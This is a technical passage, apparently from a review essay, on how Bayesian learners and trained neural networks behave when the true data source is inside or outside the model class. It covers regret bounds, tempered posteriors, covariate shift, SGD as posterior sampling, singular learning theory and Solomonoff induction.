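If the truth is outside the class, only the bound against each hypothesis remains, which *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) states for data from an arbitrary source. For independent observations, write D(S ‖ h) for the KL divergence per observation from the source to hypothesis h. After n observations,

expected excess loss over S ≤ n D(S ‖ h) + log₂ [1 / P(h)]

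The bound starts at a value set by the prior and grows by the divergence with each observation. If the closest hypothesis has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ and a divergence of 0.01 bits per observation, the bound is 30 bits after 1,000 observations and 10,020 bits after a million. In the realizable regime, the divergence would be zero and the bound would stay at 20 bits.

The inequality holds for every h, and the hypothesis that gives the lowest total can change as n grows. With more data, a better fit can outweigh a hypothesis's lower probability. Some classes contain hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth but give the truth itself zero probability. In those classes the total excess can grow without limit even though the excess per observation falls to zero, so a slowly growing total is compatible with a misfit of zero. For example, Laplace's rule has a total excess that grows roughly as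 ½ log₂ n on an 80 per cent coin.

Regret against the best hypothesis is much less informative about the regime. Vituri and Feder find that the smallest worst-case regret any predictor can achieve is approximately the same when the source may lie outside the class as when it lies inside. This regret therefore depends mainly on the hypothesis class and much less on the larger set of possible sources. Similarly, on 100 coin flips with 80 heads, Laplace's rule loses 3.3 bits more than the best coin, close to its regret of about 3 bits on the alternating flips.

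What happens to the posterior follows from the way evidence adds up. Each observation y multiplies the odds of g against h by P(y | g) / P(y | h). On average, this changes the logarithm of the odds by

D(S ‖ h) − D(S ‖ g)

If g is closer to the truth, its odds against h tend to grow exponentially. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result and explained that the posterior need not converge to anything within the set of hypotheses on which it concentrates. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but several hypotheses may be equally close to the source when it is incorrect. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to much larger classes, under conditions on the size of the class and on how much prior probability lies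 near the closest hypotheses.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

*A Research Question*, a note by the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár on how a transformer would behave outside its training family, gives a small example. A learner believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3 and considers these equally likely, but the coin is fair.

Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them, so

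posterior odds = 2^(heads − tails)

With a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails is a random walk whose typical size after n flips is about √n. After 100 flips, a difference of 10 is ordinary and gives odds of about a thousand to one. After 10,000 flips, typical odds are around 2¹⁰⁰ to one. The learner is therefore almost always nearly certain of one coin or the other. But its belief never settles, because a random walk always returns to zero eventually. The favored coin switches about 40 times on average in the first 10,000 flips.

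If the learner is nearly certain of the 2/3 coin, its average loss per flip is

−½ log₂ (2/3) − ½ log₂ (1/3) ≈ 1.085 bits

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so a learner that is nearly certain of either the 1/3 coin or the 2/3 coin has an excess loss of about 0.085 bits per flip. Over 10,000 flips, the learner's total excess loss is about 810 bits. A forecaster who always gave the two hypotheses equal weight would forecast ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = ½ and have no excess loss.

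Bayes' rule starts at this good forecast but moves away from it because the prior describes uncertainty about which coin produced the whole sequence. A fixed equal mixture would mean picking one of the two coins afresh for each flip, and the prior does not include that process. Adding a fair coin to the hypotheses would solve the problem, with a one-time extra loss of log₂ [1 / P(fair)] bits.

The learner's forecasts are also badly calibrated. When it puts the chance of heads close to 67 per cent, heads still come up half the time. It gives a confident answer about which coin is in use, although neither possible answer is right. The coin's identity is a hidden variable, which the learner infers but never observes. In the realizable regime, the posterior would settle on that variable's true value.

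Misspecification can slow learning even when one hypothesis is clearly better than the other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses a learner that considers coins with a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads, the same pair as in one of Feder and Urbanke's networks. Suppose the real chance is 60 per cent, so that the 80 per cent coin is closer. After 50 flips, the posterior fails to favour that coin about one time in ten. If the real chance were 80 per cent, this would happen about twice in a million.

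### Posteriors of the wrong width

Even when the posterior settles in the right place, its width can be misleading. Jewson (2026) reviews the large-sample theory in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. If a well-behaved model contains the truth, the posterior approaches a bell curve whose width matches the sampling error, so a 95 per cent interval contains the true parameter in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments. If the model is misspecified, the bell curve centres on the closest hypothesis, but its width generally does not match the sampling error.

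Suppose a faulty instrument records every coin flip four times, and the learner treats the records as independent flips. After 100 real flips it has 400 records. Its estimate of the chance of heads is as good as 100 flips allow, but it calculates a standard deviation half as large as it should be. Its 95 per cent intervals contain the true value only about 67 per cent of the time, and more data don't correct this.

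Tempering can. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η:

P_η(h | x) ∝ P(h) P(x | h)^η

With η = ¼, the four copies of each flip count as one, and the width is right again. Jewson notes that a single power generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. It can here because there is only one parameter and every flip has the same number of copies.

### When the posterior moves to bad hypotheses

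Grünwald and van Ommen found a case in which, unlike in the earlier examples, the posterior doesn't move towards the closest hypotheses for a long time. Their learner models a number as a weighted sum of up to 50 inputs plus random noise, and averages over models that use different numbers of inputs. It assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. In the data, only the first four inputs matter, and half of the points are "easy", with every input and the output exactly zero, while the rest are noisy.

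Under this misspecification, the posterior moved to models with many irrelevant inputs, even though the class contains a hypothesis with exactly the right four weights and the correct average noise. That hypothesis is the closest to the truth in KL divergence, has the lowest squared error, and accurately estimates its own error. The prior also gives the small models a fair amount of weight. Over the first 100 data points, the learner's average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen also found that the learner was overconfident about its accuracy, and that it recovered only with much more data.

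The same learner did very well when the noise was equally large everywhere. Raising the number of candidate inputs from 50 to 100 added hypotheses that made almost no difference when the model was correct, but greatly delayed the recovery when it was wrong. Extra hypotheses may therefore do real damage to a misspecified Bayesian learner, even though a realizable one can usually ignore them.

The learner's log loss was fine throughout, as it had to be, because the bound on the mixture's loss holds in both regimes. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the journal version of the paper, explain how log loss can be good while squared error is bad. The overfitted models make similar predictions near the easy points and different ones elsewhere, so their average forecast is narrow at zero and wide away from it. This resembles the real noise better than any single model with constant noise can. The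 average therefore has lower log loss than the best hypothesis in the class, even though the individual hypotheses in it are poor. They call this "hypercompression".

It can happen only if some average of hypotheses is closer to the truth than every single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "bad" misspecification, and call misspecification "benign" if averaging brings no improvement. Huszár's coins meet the condition for the bad kind, because their equal mixture is exactly right and each coin alone is 0.085 bits off. For neural networks, this is a reason not to infer too much from a low log loss, since a model may forecast well on average even though most of the hypotheses behind the forecast are wrong about anything else we want to know.

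### Why tempering repairs the posterior

In a simpler version of the experiment, which fits polynomials to 100 data points, a power of about 0.4 was enough to restore good predictions. The 2017 paper explains why such a repair works. Let h* be the closest hypothesis to the truth. For each hypothesis h, define a new one that gives outcome y the probability

S(y) × [P(y | h) / P(y | h*)]^η

When h = h*, the ratio is one and the new hypothesis is the true source, so the new class is realizable. The factor S(y) and the h* term are the same for every hypothesis, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. The ordinary posterior over the new class is therefore identical to the tempered posterior over the old one, and guarantees for realizable learners apply to the tempered posterior.

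The catch is that the new probabilities must not add up to more than one. Take Huszár's two hypotheses again, but suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, so that h* is the 2/3 coin. For the 1/3 coin, the formula gives 0.6 × (1/2)^η for heads and 0.4 × 2^η for tails. With η = 1 these add up to 1.1, which isn't possible for probabilities. With η = ½ they add up to 0.99, and one can assign the missing 0.01 to an outcome that never occurs. The price is slower learning, by a factor of roughly 1/η. (For a fair coin no positive η works, because the two hypotheses are equally close and there is nothing for the posterior to settle on. A very small η would still help the forecasts, by keeping the weights nearly equal for longer.)

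In practice nobody knows S, so the learner has to choose η from data. Choosing the η with the lowest ordinary log loss doesn't work, because hypercompression lowers that loss and the chosen value tends to be near one. Grünwald and van Ommen instead score each η by the expected loss of a forecast from one hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. This loss is low only if the individual hypotheses are good.

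Tempering can help even when the model is correct, so an improvement from tempering does not prove misspecification. In one of their experiments, the model was correct but the true weights were much smaller than the prior implied, and the tempered posterior still had lower squared error than the standard posterior. The direction of tempering also matters, because the repair uses a power below one (a warm posterior), whereas much of the debate about tempering in neural networks concerns cold posteriors, which use a power above one.

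### New inputs and importance weighting

The two regimes also lead to different predictions about covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between training (the source) and use (the target) but the relation of input to output stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to fit a model. Plain maximum likelihood picks the parameters that give the source data the highest probability. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its input's target density to its source density.

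If the model is well-specified and meets some regularity conditions, plain maximum likelihood has an excess loss on the target of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

for n source examples. The matrices I_S and I_T are the Fisher information on the source and on the target. I_S measures how precisely the source data determine each parameter, I_T measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the target, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, apart from a logarithmic term in the upper bound.

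For a straight line with constant noise, trained on inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], the trace is 2 if the target is also [0, 1] and 14 if the target is [1, 2]. With the shift, it takes seven times as many examples to reach the same error. But the error still goes to zero, because the line that is right on [0, 1] is also right on [1, 2].

Now suppose that the true relation is y = x² and the learner still fits a straight line. On [0, 1] the best line is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056, on that interval but about 1.34 on [1, 2]. The best line for [1, 2] is y = 3x − 13/6, which also has an error of about 0.0056 there. With more data from [0, 1], the fitted line would approach y = x − 1/6, and its error on [1, 2] would approach 1.34.

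Importance weighting can't help in this example because there are no source inputs in the target region to upweight. The guarantee for weighting in Ge and colleagues requires a bounded density ratio, which this example lacks. Suppose instead that a tenth of the source inputs come from [1, 2]. The best unweighted line then has an error of about 0.29 on the target. Weighting gives the examples from [0, 1] a weight of zero and the others a weight of ten, so with enough data it finds the line with an error of 0.0056. This ignores nine tenths of the examples, which would be wasteful if the truth were a straight line.

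The theory is less complete for misspecified models. Ge and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer where the weighted version converges to the right one, but their proof that weighting is optimal covers only specially chosen cases. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, find the same division between well-specified and misspecified models in kernel regression, whose function classes range from straight lines to very large sets of smooth functions. Unweighted regression converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and weighted regression converges to the best one for the test inputs. These approximations are the same if the class contains the true function. The paper suggests that overparameterization makes models more robust to covariate shift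 because it brings them closer to being well-specified. If so, weighting should matter little for large networks, which experiments on deep networks can test.

### What the shift theorem leaves out

Ge and colleagues similarly argue that their theorem is relevant because modern models are so expressive that the model class nearly contains the truth. However, the theorem also requires the source Fisher information matrix to be invertible, which means the source data must give some information about every direction in which the parameters can change. Overparameterized networks generally don't meet this condition, so the size that makes realizability plausible also usually prevents the theorem from applying.

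To see what can go wrong, let the learner fit

y = a + bx + dx² + c max(0, x − 1)

The true function, y = x², is in this class, with d = 1 and the other parameters at zero. But the last term is zero throughout [0, 1], so the source data contain no information about c. If c starts at a random value, it stays there during training because its gradient is always zero. The resulting mean squared error on [1, 2] is c²/3, however much source data is used. For c = 2 this is 1.33, almost the same as for the misspecified line.

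This is underspecification, so a persistent failure on new inputs doesn't imply misspecification. Underspecification is also why I_S matters more than the number of parameters. Some changes to a network's weights are harmless, such as doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving the weights out of it, which leaves the network's function the same on all inputs. The harmful changes are those that have no effect on the source but a large effect on the target. Ge and colleagues list covariate shift without an invertible Fisher matrix as a problem for future work.

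### Forecasts and actions

Guarantees about forecasts don't carry over to actions without further assumptions. Huszár's coin is an example from the misspecified regime. A learner who is nearly certain of the 2/3 coin will pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next flip lands heads, though the ticket is worth only 50 cents. When its belief switches, it will overpay for tails. Anyone who knows what it believes can expect to win almost 17 cents from it on most flips, for as long as it keeps playing.

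Realizability rules out this kind of lasting error in the forecasts, but it doesn't ensure good actions. An agent whose prior makes a useful lever look dangerous may never pull it, and so never get the data that would correct the prior, unless it has a reason to explore. Demski and Garrabrant describe two optimality results for AIXI, both of which assume realizability. The first is that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from its prior, which they regard as close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. The second, more informative result applies to a version modified to act somewhat randomly, by a method called Thompson sampling. This version does as well as possible in the long run in any environment that a computer program with access to random numbers could generate.

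### Observations that distinguish the regimes

The table lists the signs of each regime in a learner that is close to Bayesian. A misspecified model will still look realizable if the misfit is too small to detect in the data. A model that has not been trained enough can also look misspecified when it isn't.

| Observation | If the source is realizable | If the source is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
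| Excess loss over the true source as data accumulate | The total levels off if the truth has a grain of prior probability, and grows about logarithmically for a smooth family such as all coins | The total usually grows in proportion to the data, at about the misfit per observation |
| Tempering with a power below one | Mostly slows learning, though it can help if the prior is poor | Can restore the width of the posterior and move it to better hypotheses |
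| Importance weighting under covariate shift | Unnecessary if the source data determine the parameters, and often wasteful | Can be needed to find the best hypothesis for the target, provided that source and target inputs overlap |
| Calibration | Forecasts approach the true probabilities, and in well-behaved models intervals have the stated coverage | Forecasts and intervals can stay wrong even when the posterior is very narrow |
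| Recovery of hidden variables | The posterior settles on the true value if the observations can reveal it | The posterior can be nearly certain of a wrong value, or keep switching between values |

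## Whether training approximates Bayesian inference over weights

The predictions for an exact Bayesian apply to trained networks only if training resembles Bayesian inference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, ends at a single setting of the weights and doesn't compute a posterior. Several researchers have nevertheless argued that training with SGD is roughly equivalent to drawing a hypothesis at random from a Bayesian posterior.

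A network with random initial weights computes some function, and over many draws of the weights, some functions appear more often than others. These frequencies form a prior over functions. If the labels contain no noise, Bayes' rule removes every function that gets a training example wrong and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The claim is that SGD finds each remaining function with roughly its posterior probability.

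### The prior in a random network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, measured this prior for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 r). If this pattern continues through the whole ranking, the probabilities range from about 1 in 89 to about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹.

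The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could describe their 128 outputs briefly. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The bound is compatible with a uniform prior over functions, but if some functions are far more probable than average, they must be simple.

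Almost every noise-free target is realizable for this network, so the important difference between targets is their prior probability. If all functions were equally probable, each would have prior probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and the bound on a Bayesian's total loss over the 128 inputs would be 128 bits, which is no better than guessing. Under the measured prior, the bound is about 26 bits for any of the million most probable functions. For a typical function, which ranks much lower, the bound is about 133 bits. This fits the experiments, in which the trained network generalized badly when the target was complex.

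### Support and inductive bias

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe the same contrast in general terms. They call the datasets to which a model gives positive probability its support, and how it distributes probability among them its inductive bias. With wide support and a suitable inductive bias, the posterior converges quickly to the truth. If the model spreads its probability too evenly, the posterior converges slowly, even though the support includes the truth. If the support excludes the truth, the posterior converges to a wrong answer.

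Wilson and Izmailov favour very flexible models. To fit a curve to monthly airline passenger numbers, they would choose a polynomial of degree 10,000, with a sensible prior on its coefficients, over the straight line or cubic that most people would choose, because some setting of the coefficients describes reality better than any line or cubic can. They add that the truth probably lies outside all three classes.

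Wide support in this sense is weaker than realizability because it concerns finite datasets, not the source that produces them. For example, Laplace's rule gives positive probability to every finite sequence of heads and tails, including alternating ones, even though the alternating source is outside its hypothesis class.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also use "realizable" in a weaker sense than the one here, for a network that can reach zero training error on any training set of a given size. Their guarantee about generalization needs no more than this. Let U be the set of functions that fit all m training examples, and P(U) its prior probability. If training picks functions from U in proportion to their prior probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the expected error rate ε satisfies

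−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With 10,000 examples, two possible labels and δ = 0.05, a prior that treats all labellings as equally probable gives a P(U) of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and an error bound of 50 per cent. If P(U) is 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is still tiny, the bound drops below 10 per cent. A broad prior can therefore support useful guarantees if it favours the right kind of function.

This bound, like the one on a mixture's loss, can hold whether or not the true source is in the class. But it depends on SGD sampling the functions in U roughly as the prior would, which Valle Pérez and colleagues introduced as an informal assumption.

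### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested that assumption by counting. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST to tell even digits from odd ones. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

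To estimate how often SGD finds each function, they started from fresh random weights, trained until the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded its labels for the 100 test images. They did this a million times and counted how often each list of labels came up.

The Bayesian probability is harder to estimate, because randomly drawn weights almost never give a network that fits 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues used the fact that a very wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions. With squared-error loss, its posterior has an exact formula. They drew a million functions from that posterior, turned the outputs into labels, and counted again.

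The two counts agreed closely. The same few tens of functions, out of 10³⁰, made up 90 per cent of the probability in each, and their probabilities mostly matched to within a factor of ten. The functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

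Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for images of clothing, film reviews and a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. They used convolutional networks for some of the images and a recurrent network for the reviews, and tried several variants of SGD. Many of these runs used cross-entropy loss, for which the Gaussian process posterior has no exact formula and had to be approximated. The match was looser in those runs, possibly because of this extra approximation.

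They offer a heuristic explanation. Each function occupies some volume in weight space, and its Bayesian probability is proportional to that volume. SGD is more likely to end at a function if more starting points lead to it. A function's volume and the number of starting points that lead to it are different quantities, but when volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with a much larger volume will usually also be reached from more starting points.

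### Where SGD and the posterior differ

Some training choices change the result without affecting the posterior. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, increasing the number of images per update from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. Making each update four times as large then reduced the error to 2.14 per cent. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but doubling the error rate can matter a great deal in practice.

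The agreement was much weaker with corrupted labels. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 per cent of the training labels, the average error on the test images was 13.4 per cent for SGD and 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3 per cent of the Gaussian process draws but only 24.3 per cent of the SGD runs. They attribute this to corrupted labels weakening the preference for a few simple functions, so that differences in volume no longer outweigh other factors.

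This exception matters for realizability because the hypotheses in the basic set-up are functions that assign each image one fixed label, so they don't include a source that changes labels at random. The experiment therefore suggests that SGD may stop resembling the posterior in a case where the posterior's assumptions fail. One experiment can't show that misspecification in general has this effect, since the weaker preference for simple functions would explain the result just as well.

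Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs the method requires, and functions with many errors are so rare that SGD never produced them in the samples. Counting can't work for a language model, because no two training runs would produce the same function on any sizeable test set. The comparison also covers only labels, not the probabilities that a language model outputs.

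### Random networks that fit the data

A later theoretical paper, *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026), examines how well a network would generalize if only its architecture helped. It studies a learner that draws its weights uniformly at random from all settings that fit the training data to within a tolerance τ. This procedure, which no one could run on a large network, is a single draw from the posterior under a uniform prior on the weights.

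Suppose that a small network with width w and depth d reproduces the target everywhere to within τ/2, and that the learner uses a larger network with width W and depth D. Madhow and Wang prove that, with high probability, the chance of an error above τ on a new input is at most of order

w d W D / n

for n examples, apart from logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output. The large network has about W²D weights, so the guarantee depends much less on its size than a count of the weights would suggest.

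The proof embeds the small network in the large one. In each layer, w units copy the small network, with weights close to the original ones. The other units receive almost no signal from these and have strongly negative biases, so they output zero, and the weights leading out of them can take any value. For w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the construction restricts about 100,000 weights and leaves nearly ten million free. If each restricted weight can vary over at least a fraction 1/q of its range, the networks that contain a copy take up at least about q⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the weight space.

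A network whose chance of error is t or more fits all n examples with probability at most e⁻ᵗⁿ. Such networks are therefore unlikely to make up much of the set that fits every example once tn exceeds 100,000 × ln q. The reasoning is the same as for a grain of truth, except that the volume of the hidden copies replaces the prior probability of the truth. In this example, the bound is also useless with fewer than 100,000 examples, and guaranteeing a low error takes considerably more.

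The paper also covers targets that no ReLU network (a network of rectified linear units) can match everywhere to within the tolerance. One example is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and so must take wrong values near the jump. For these targets, the theorem assumes a sequence of small networks that come within τ/2 of the target except on a set of inputs with probability at most εₙ, where their error stays bounded. It also requires that the inputs aren't too concentrated and that the large network has some spare width and a sufficiently wide range of weights. The bound on the chance of error then gains a term of order W εₙ, ignoring logarithmic factors and the depth of the small networks.

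For a step at zero and inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], two hidden units can produce a steep ramp of width 1/n. An input lands on the ramp with probability 1/(2n), so the chance that at least one of the n examples does is about 39 per cent. If one does, the proof adds a narrow spike that corrects the network's output at that point. The bound on the error falls to zero as n grows.

So this theorem concerns approximate realizability, where the target is strictly outside the class, but the permitted weights grow with the data and the region where the best small network fails shrinks as fast as the sample could reveal it. If the misfit instead persists, with the small networks always failing on 1 per cent of inputs, the extra term is at least W/100, which exceeds one for any network wider than 100 units. The same problem affects the paper's result for a fixed share of corrupted labels. Madhow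 and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic, so the step from random networks to SGD still rests on experiments like those of Mingard and colleagues.

### Singular learning theory

The volume of good weights is also the central quantity in singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) introduces the theory for neural networks. A statistical model is singular if different weights can produce the same distribution, or if its Fisher information matrix isn't invertible. Neural networks meet both conditions, so the usual large-sample formulas don't apply to them.

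Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the true source to the network with weights w. The source is realizable if K(w) = 0 for some w. In that case, the prior probability of the weights with K(w) < t shrinks in proportion to tᵏ for small t (sometimes with a logarithmic factor), and the exponent k is the learning coefficient, which the literature usually writes as λ. For n examples, the expected KL divergence of the posterior predictive from the truth is about

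λ / n

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. A coin has one parameter, so λ = ½. Adding up ½ × 1/n over many flips gives the logarithmic growth in total loss seen when Laplace's rule predicts an 80 per cent coin. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and can be much lower. It also depends on the target, and Murfet and colleagues found that λ is lower for simpler targets. In this sense too, a large network can behave like a small model when the truth is simple.

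The formula λ/n gives the error of a prediction averaged over the posterior. A single best-fitting network has an error of C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in a singular model. SGD produces one network, so λ/n may underestimate its error even under realizability.

If the source isn't realizable, the smallest value of K(w) is positive, and Murfet and colleagues note that the theory needs modification. They point to Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance, which concerns the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the closest hypothesis and some other hypothesis give to an observation. The average square of this logarithm must be at most a constant times its average. Huszár's two coins violate the condition when the real coin is fair, because the logarithm is then +1 or −1 bit with equal probability, so its average is zero and its average square is one. The earlier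 calculation showed that the posterior never settles in that case.

If the condition holds, the expected divergence is roughly the misfit plus a learning term, λ/n, with the divergence and the misfit in the same units. The learning term is larger than the misfit until n reaches about λ divided by the misfit. For λ = 64 and a misfit of 10⁻⁵, that is 6.4 million examples. With much less data, the learner's error looks like it would in the realizable case.

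### Learning the zero function

The essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that the learning coefficient λ is irrelevant at realistic amounts of data, even when the source is realizable. Its example is a network with one input, 128 hidden units and 256 weights that must learn to output zero. This should be a favourable case for the theory. The network outputs zero whenever the 128 output weights are zero, whatever the other 128 are, so λ is 128/2 = 64, half the value for a regular model with 256 parameters.

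A coefficient of 64 means that each time the amount of data doubles, the share of weights that remain plausible shrinks by a factor of 2⁶⁴. The essay's author argues that the shrinkage is far slower in practice. One can write the network's output as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree, and for normally distributed inputs the loss is the sum of their squared coefficients. With smooth hidden units, the coefficients of high-degree terms are too small to detect with a realistic dataset, so the data constrain only a few combinations of the weights. The author estimates that the number of detectable terms grows as the square of log n and that the effective coefficient grows at the same rate, so it would reach 64 only with an astronomically large dataset.

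A sampling experiment agreed with the estimate, although the author concedes that this part of the argument isn't a proof and that such measurements are delicate. The upper limit on the effective coefficient is better supported, since it depends only on the coefficients decaying rapidly. This limit also implies that the network learns zero with less data than λ/n predicts.

The criticism is compatible with the basic Bayesian picture, in which generalization depends on the volume of weights with low loss. But the author denies that the exact geometry of the zero-loss set determines that volume at any practical scale. By the same reasoning, the distinction between K(w) = 0 and a very small positive K(w) matters less, because a dataset that can't distinguish the true function from its near neighbours also can't show whether the true function is in the class.

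### Networks and Solomonoff induction

A preference for simple functions can be compared to Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. If trained networks approximated Solomonoff induction, one might hope that they would share its hypothesis class, which contains every computable source.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove such a connection. They use a language model to compress a text. The compressed text and some bookkeeping then form a program that reproduces the original, and a model with a lower loss gives a shorter program. The full program would also have to contain the model, which adds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits for a trillion 16-bit weights. Wan and Mei avoid this extra length by building the trained weights into the universal machine, the reference computer that runs the programs. Adding up the prior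 weights of these short programs then gives a lower bound on the Solomonoff prior for that machine.

But the same steps work for any computable predictor. One could build Laplace's rule into the machine and call the rule an approximation to Solomonoff induction, although it can't even learn that flips alternate. In the philosophical review *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that for any actual prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and limits on computation under which the method counts as an approximation. Describing a network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't show what it can learn.

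Sterkenburg also explains why no computable learner can learn every computable source, the property that makes Solomonoff induction attractive. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor of bits, we can build a sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far and choosing as the next bit one to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor incurs a log loss of at least 1 bit on every observation. A trained network with a computable update rule is such a predictor, so there is always a computable source that it can't learn. The argument doesn't show that such sources are common, since this one, unlike ordinary data, is built from the predictor's own forecasts.

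According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff induction converges because it gives every computable source some prior weight, not because it favors simplicity, and any computable approximation loses that guarantee. So a network could share the preference for simple functions and still give no prior weight to the sources that matter. Sterkenburg applies this to 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the prior of a small network closely follows a complexity measure based on a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting as a description of one particular bias, and thinks the useful next step is to ask which data that bias suits.

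*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a more specific result for looped transformers with fixed-precision weights. These networks apply the same layer repeatedly and can in principle run any program. If the shortest program for a complex function is K bits long, the smallest total weight size (in suitable units) with which such a network can compute it is approximately K / log₂ K. For a program of a million bits, this is about 50,000. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, would therefore favour short programs if training found the best possible solution.

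Musat doesn't claim that training finds it. The paper also suggests that common priors over weights probably don't match Solomonoff's prior. If one draws each weight independently, then as the networks grow, either the chance of a small total weight size approaches zero or almost all the networks never produce any output. This leaves open what prior over functions the networks with large weights produce. Musat's result connects one kind of simplicity to an ideal optimum, but it doesn't show that the networks people train assign a useful amount of probability to the true source.

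Musat mentions a proposal by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) to measure a program's length relative to all existing information. This might answer the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary, because it could make some machines more reasonable than others. But Putnam's argument applies whichever machine one chooses.

### Posterior sampling without the truth

A learner can sample exactly from its posterior whether the problem is realizable or misspecified. For linear models, Mingard and colleagues cite a 2017 result that gradient descent from normally distributed random weights ends at an exact draw from the posterior. This holds regardless of how the data were generated. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs and 100 training examples, and the true output is the product of two inputs. Each training run would be an exact posterior draw, so a comparison between SGD and the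 posterior would show complete agreement, even though every learned function would be wrong.

The agreement between SGD and Bayesian inference is a reason to take a network's prior seriously. If SGD roughly follows the posterior, bounds that depend on how much prior probability lies near the truth should roughly describe trained networks. When digits are classified as even or odd, the posterior's error of 1.6 per cent means that most of the posterior probability belongs to functions close to the truth. The network is therefore approximately realizable for labels on that kind of image, at the precision that 100 test images allow. This conclusion comes from the low error, however, and the resemblance to Bayesian inference only helps to explain it.

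If a trained network is like one draw from the posterior, it doesn't average over hypotheses at the level of weights, so its log loss is that of a single hypothesis. A misspecified network therefore can't show the hypercompression that Grünwald and van Ommen describe, in which averaging over hypotheses gives a lower log loss than the best hypothesis in the class. An ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several separately trained networks, could have a lower loss than any network that the architecture can express.

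## What exact Bayesian neural networks reveal about misspecification

An ordinarily trained network may forecast badly because of a fault in the model or because training only roughly approximates the posterior over the network's weights. Researchers can separate these causes by sampling from that posterior as exactly as they can and averaging the sampled networks' forecasts. A network used this way is called a Bayesian neural network.

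If the model is right, no other forecast can beat the posterior predictive on average. Suppose a source is drawn from the prior and generates the training data D, then the label y of a new input x. Given x and D, the probability of y is exactly the posterior predictive Q(y | x, D). Any other forecast R has a higher expected loss, by the KL divergence KL(Q ‖ R). This argument doesn't depend on how common x is, so it also covers unfamiliar inputs, as long as the choice of inputs gives no information about the source.

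This guarantee holds on average over sources drawn from the prior, so another forecaster can do better on a single source. If a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.8 does better than Laplace's rule, although the coin is in the rule's hypothesis class. Being outperformed on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of misspecification. If the same departure from the posterior keeps improving predictions across datasets and networks, the data probably don't resemble draws from the model.

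### Function class, noise model and prior

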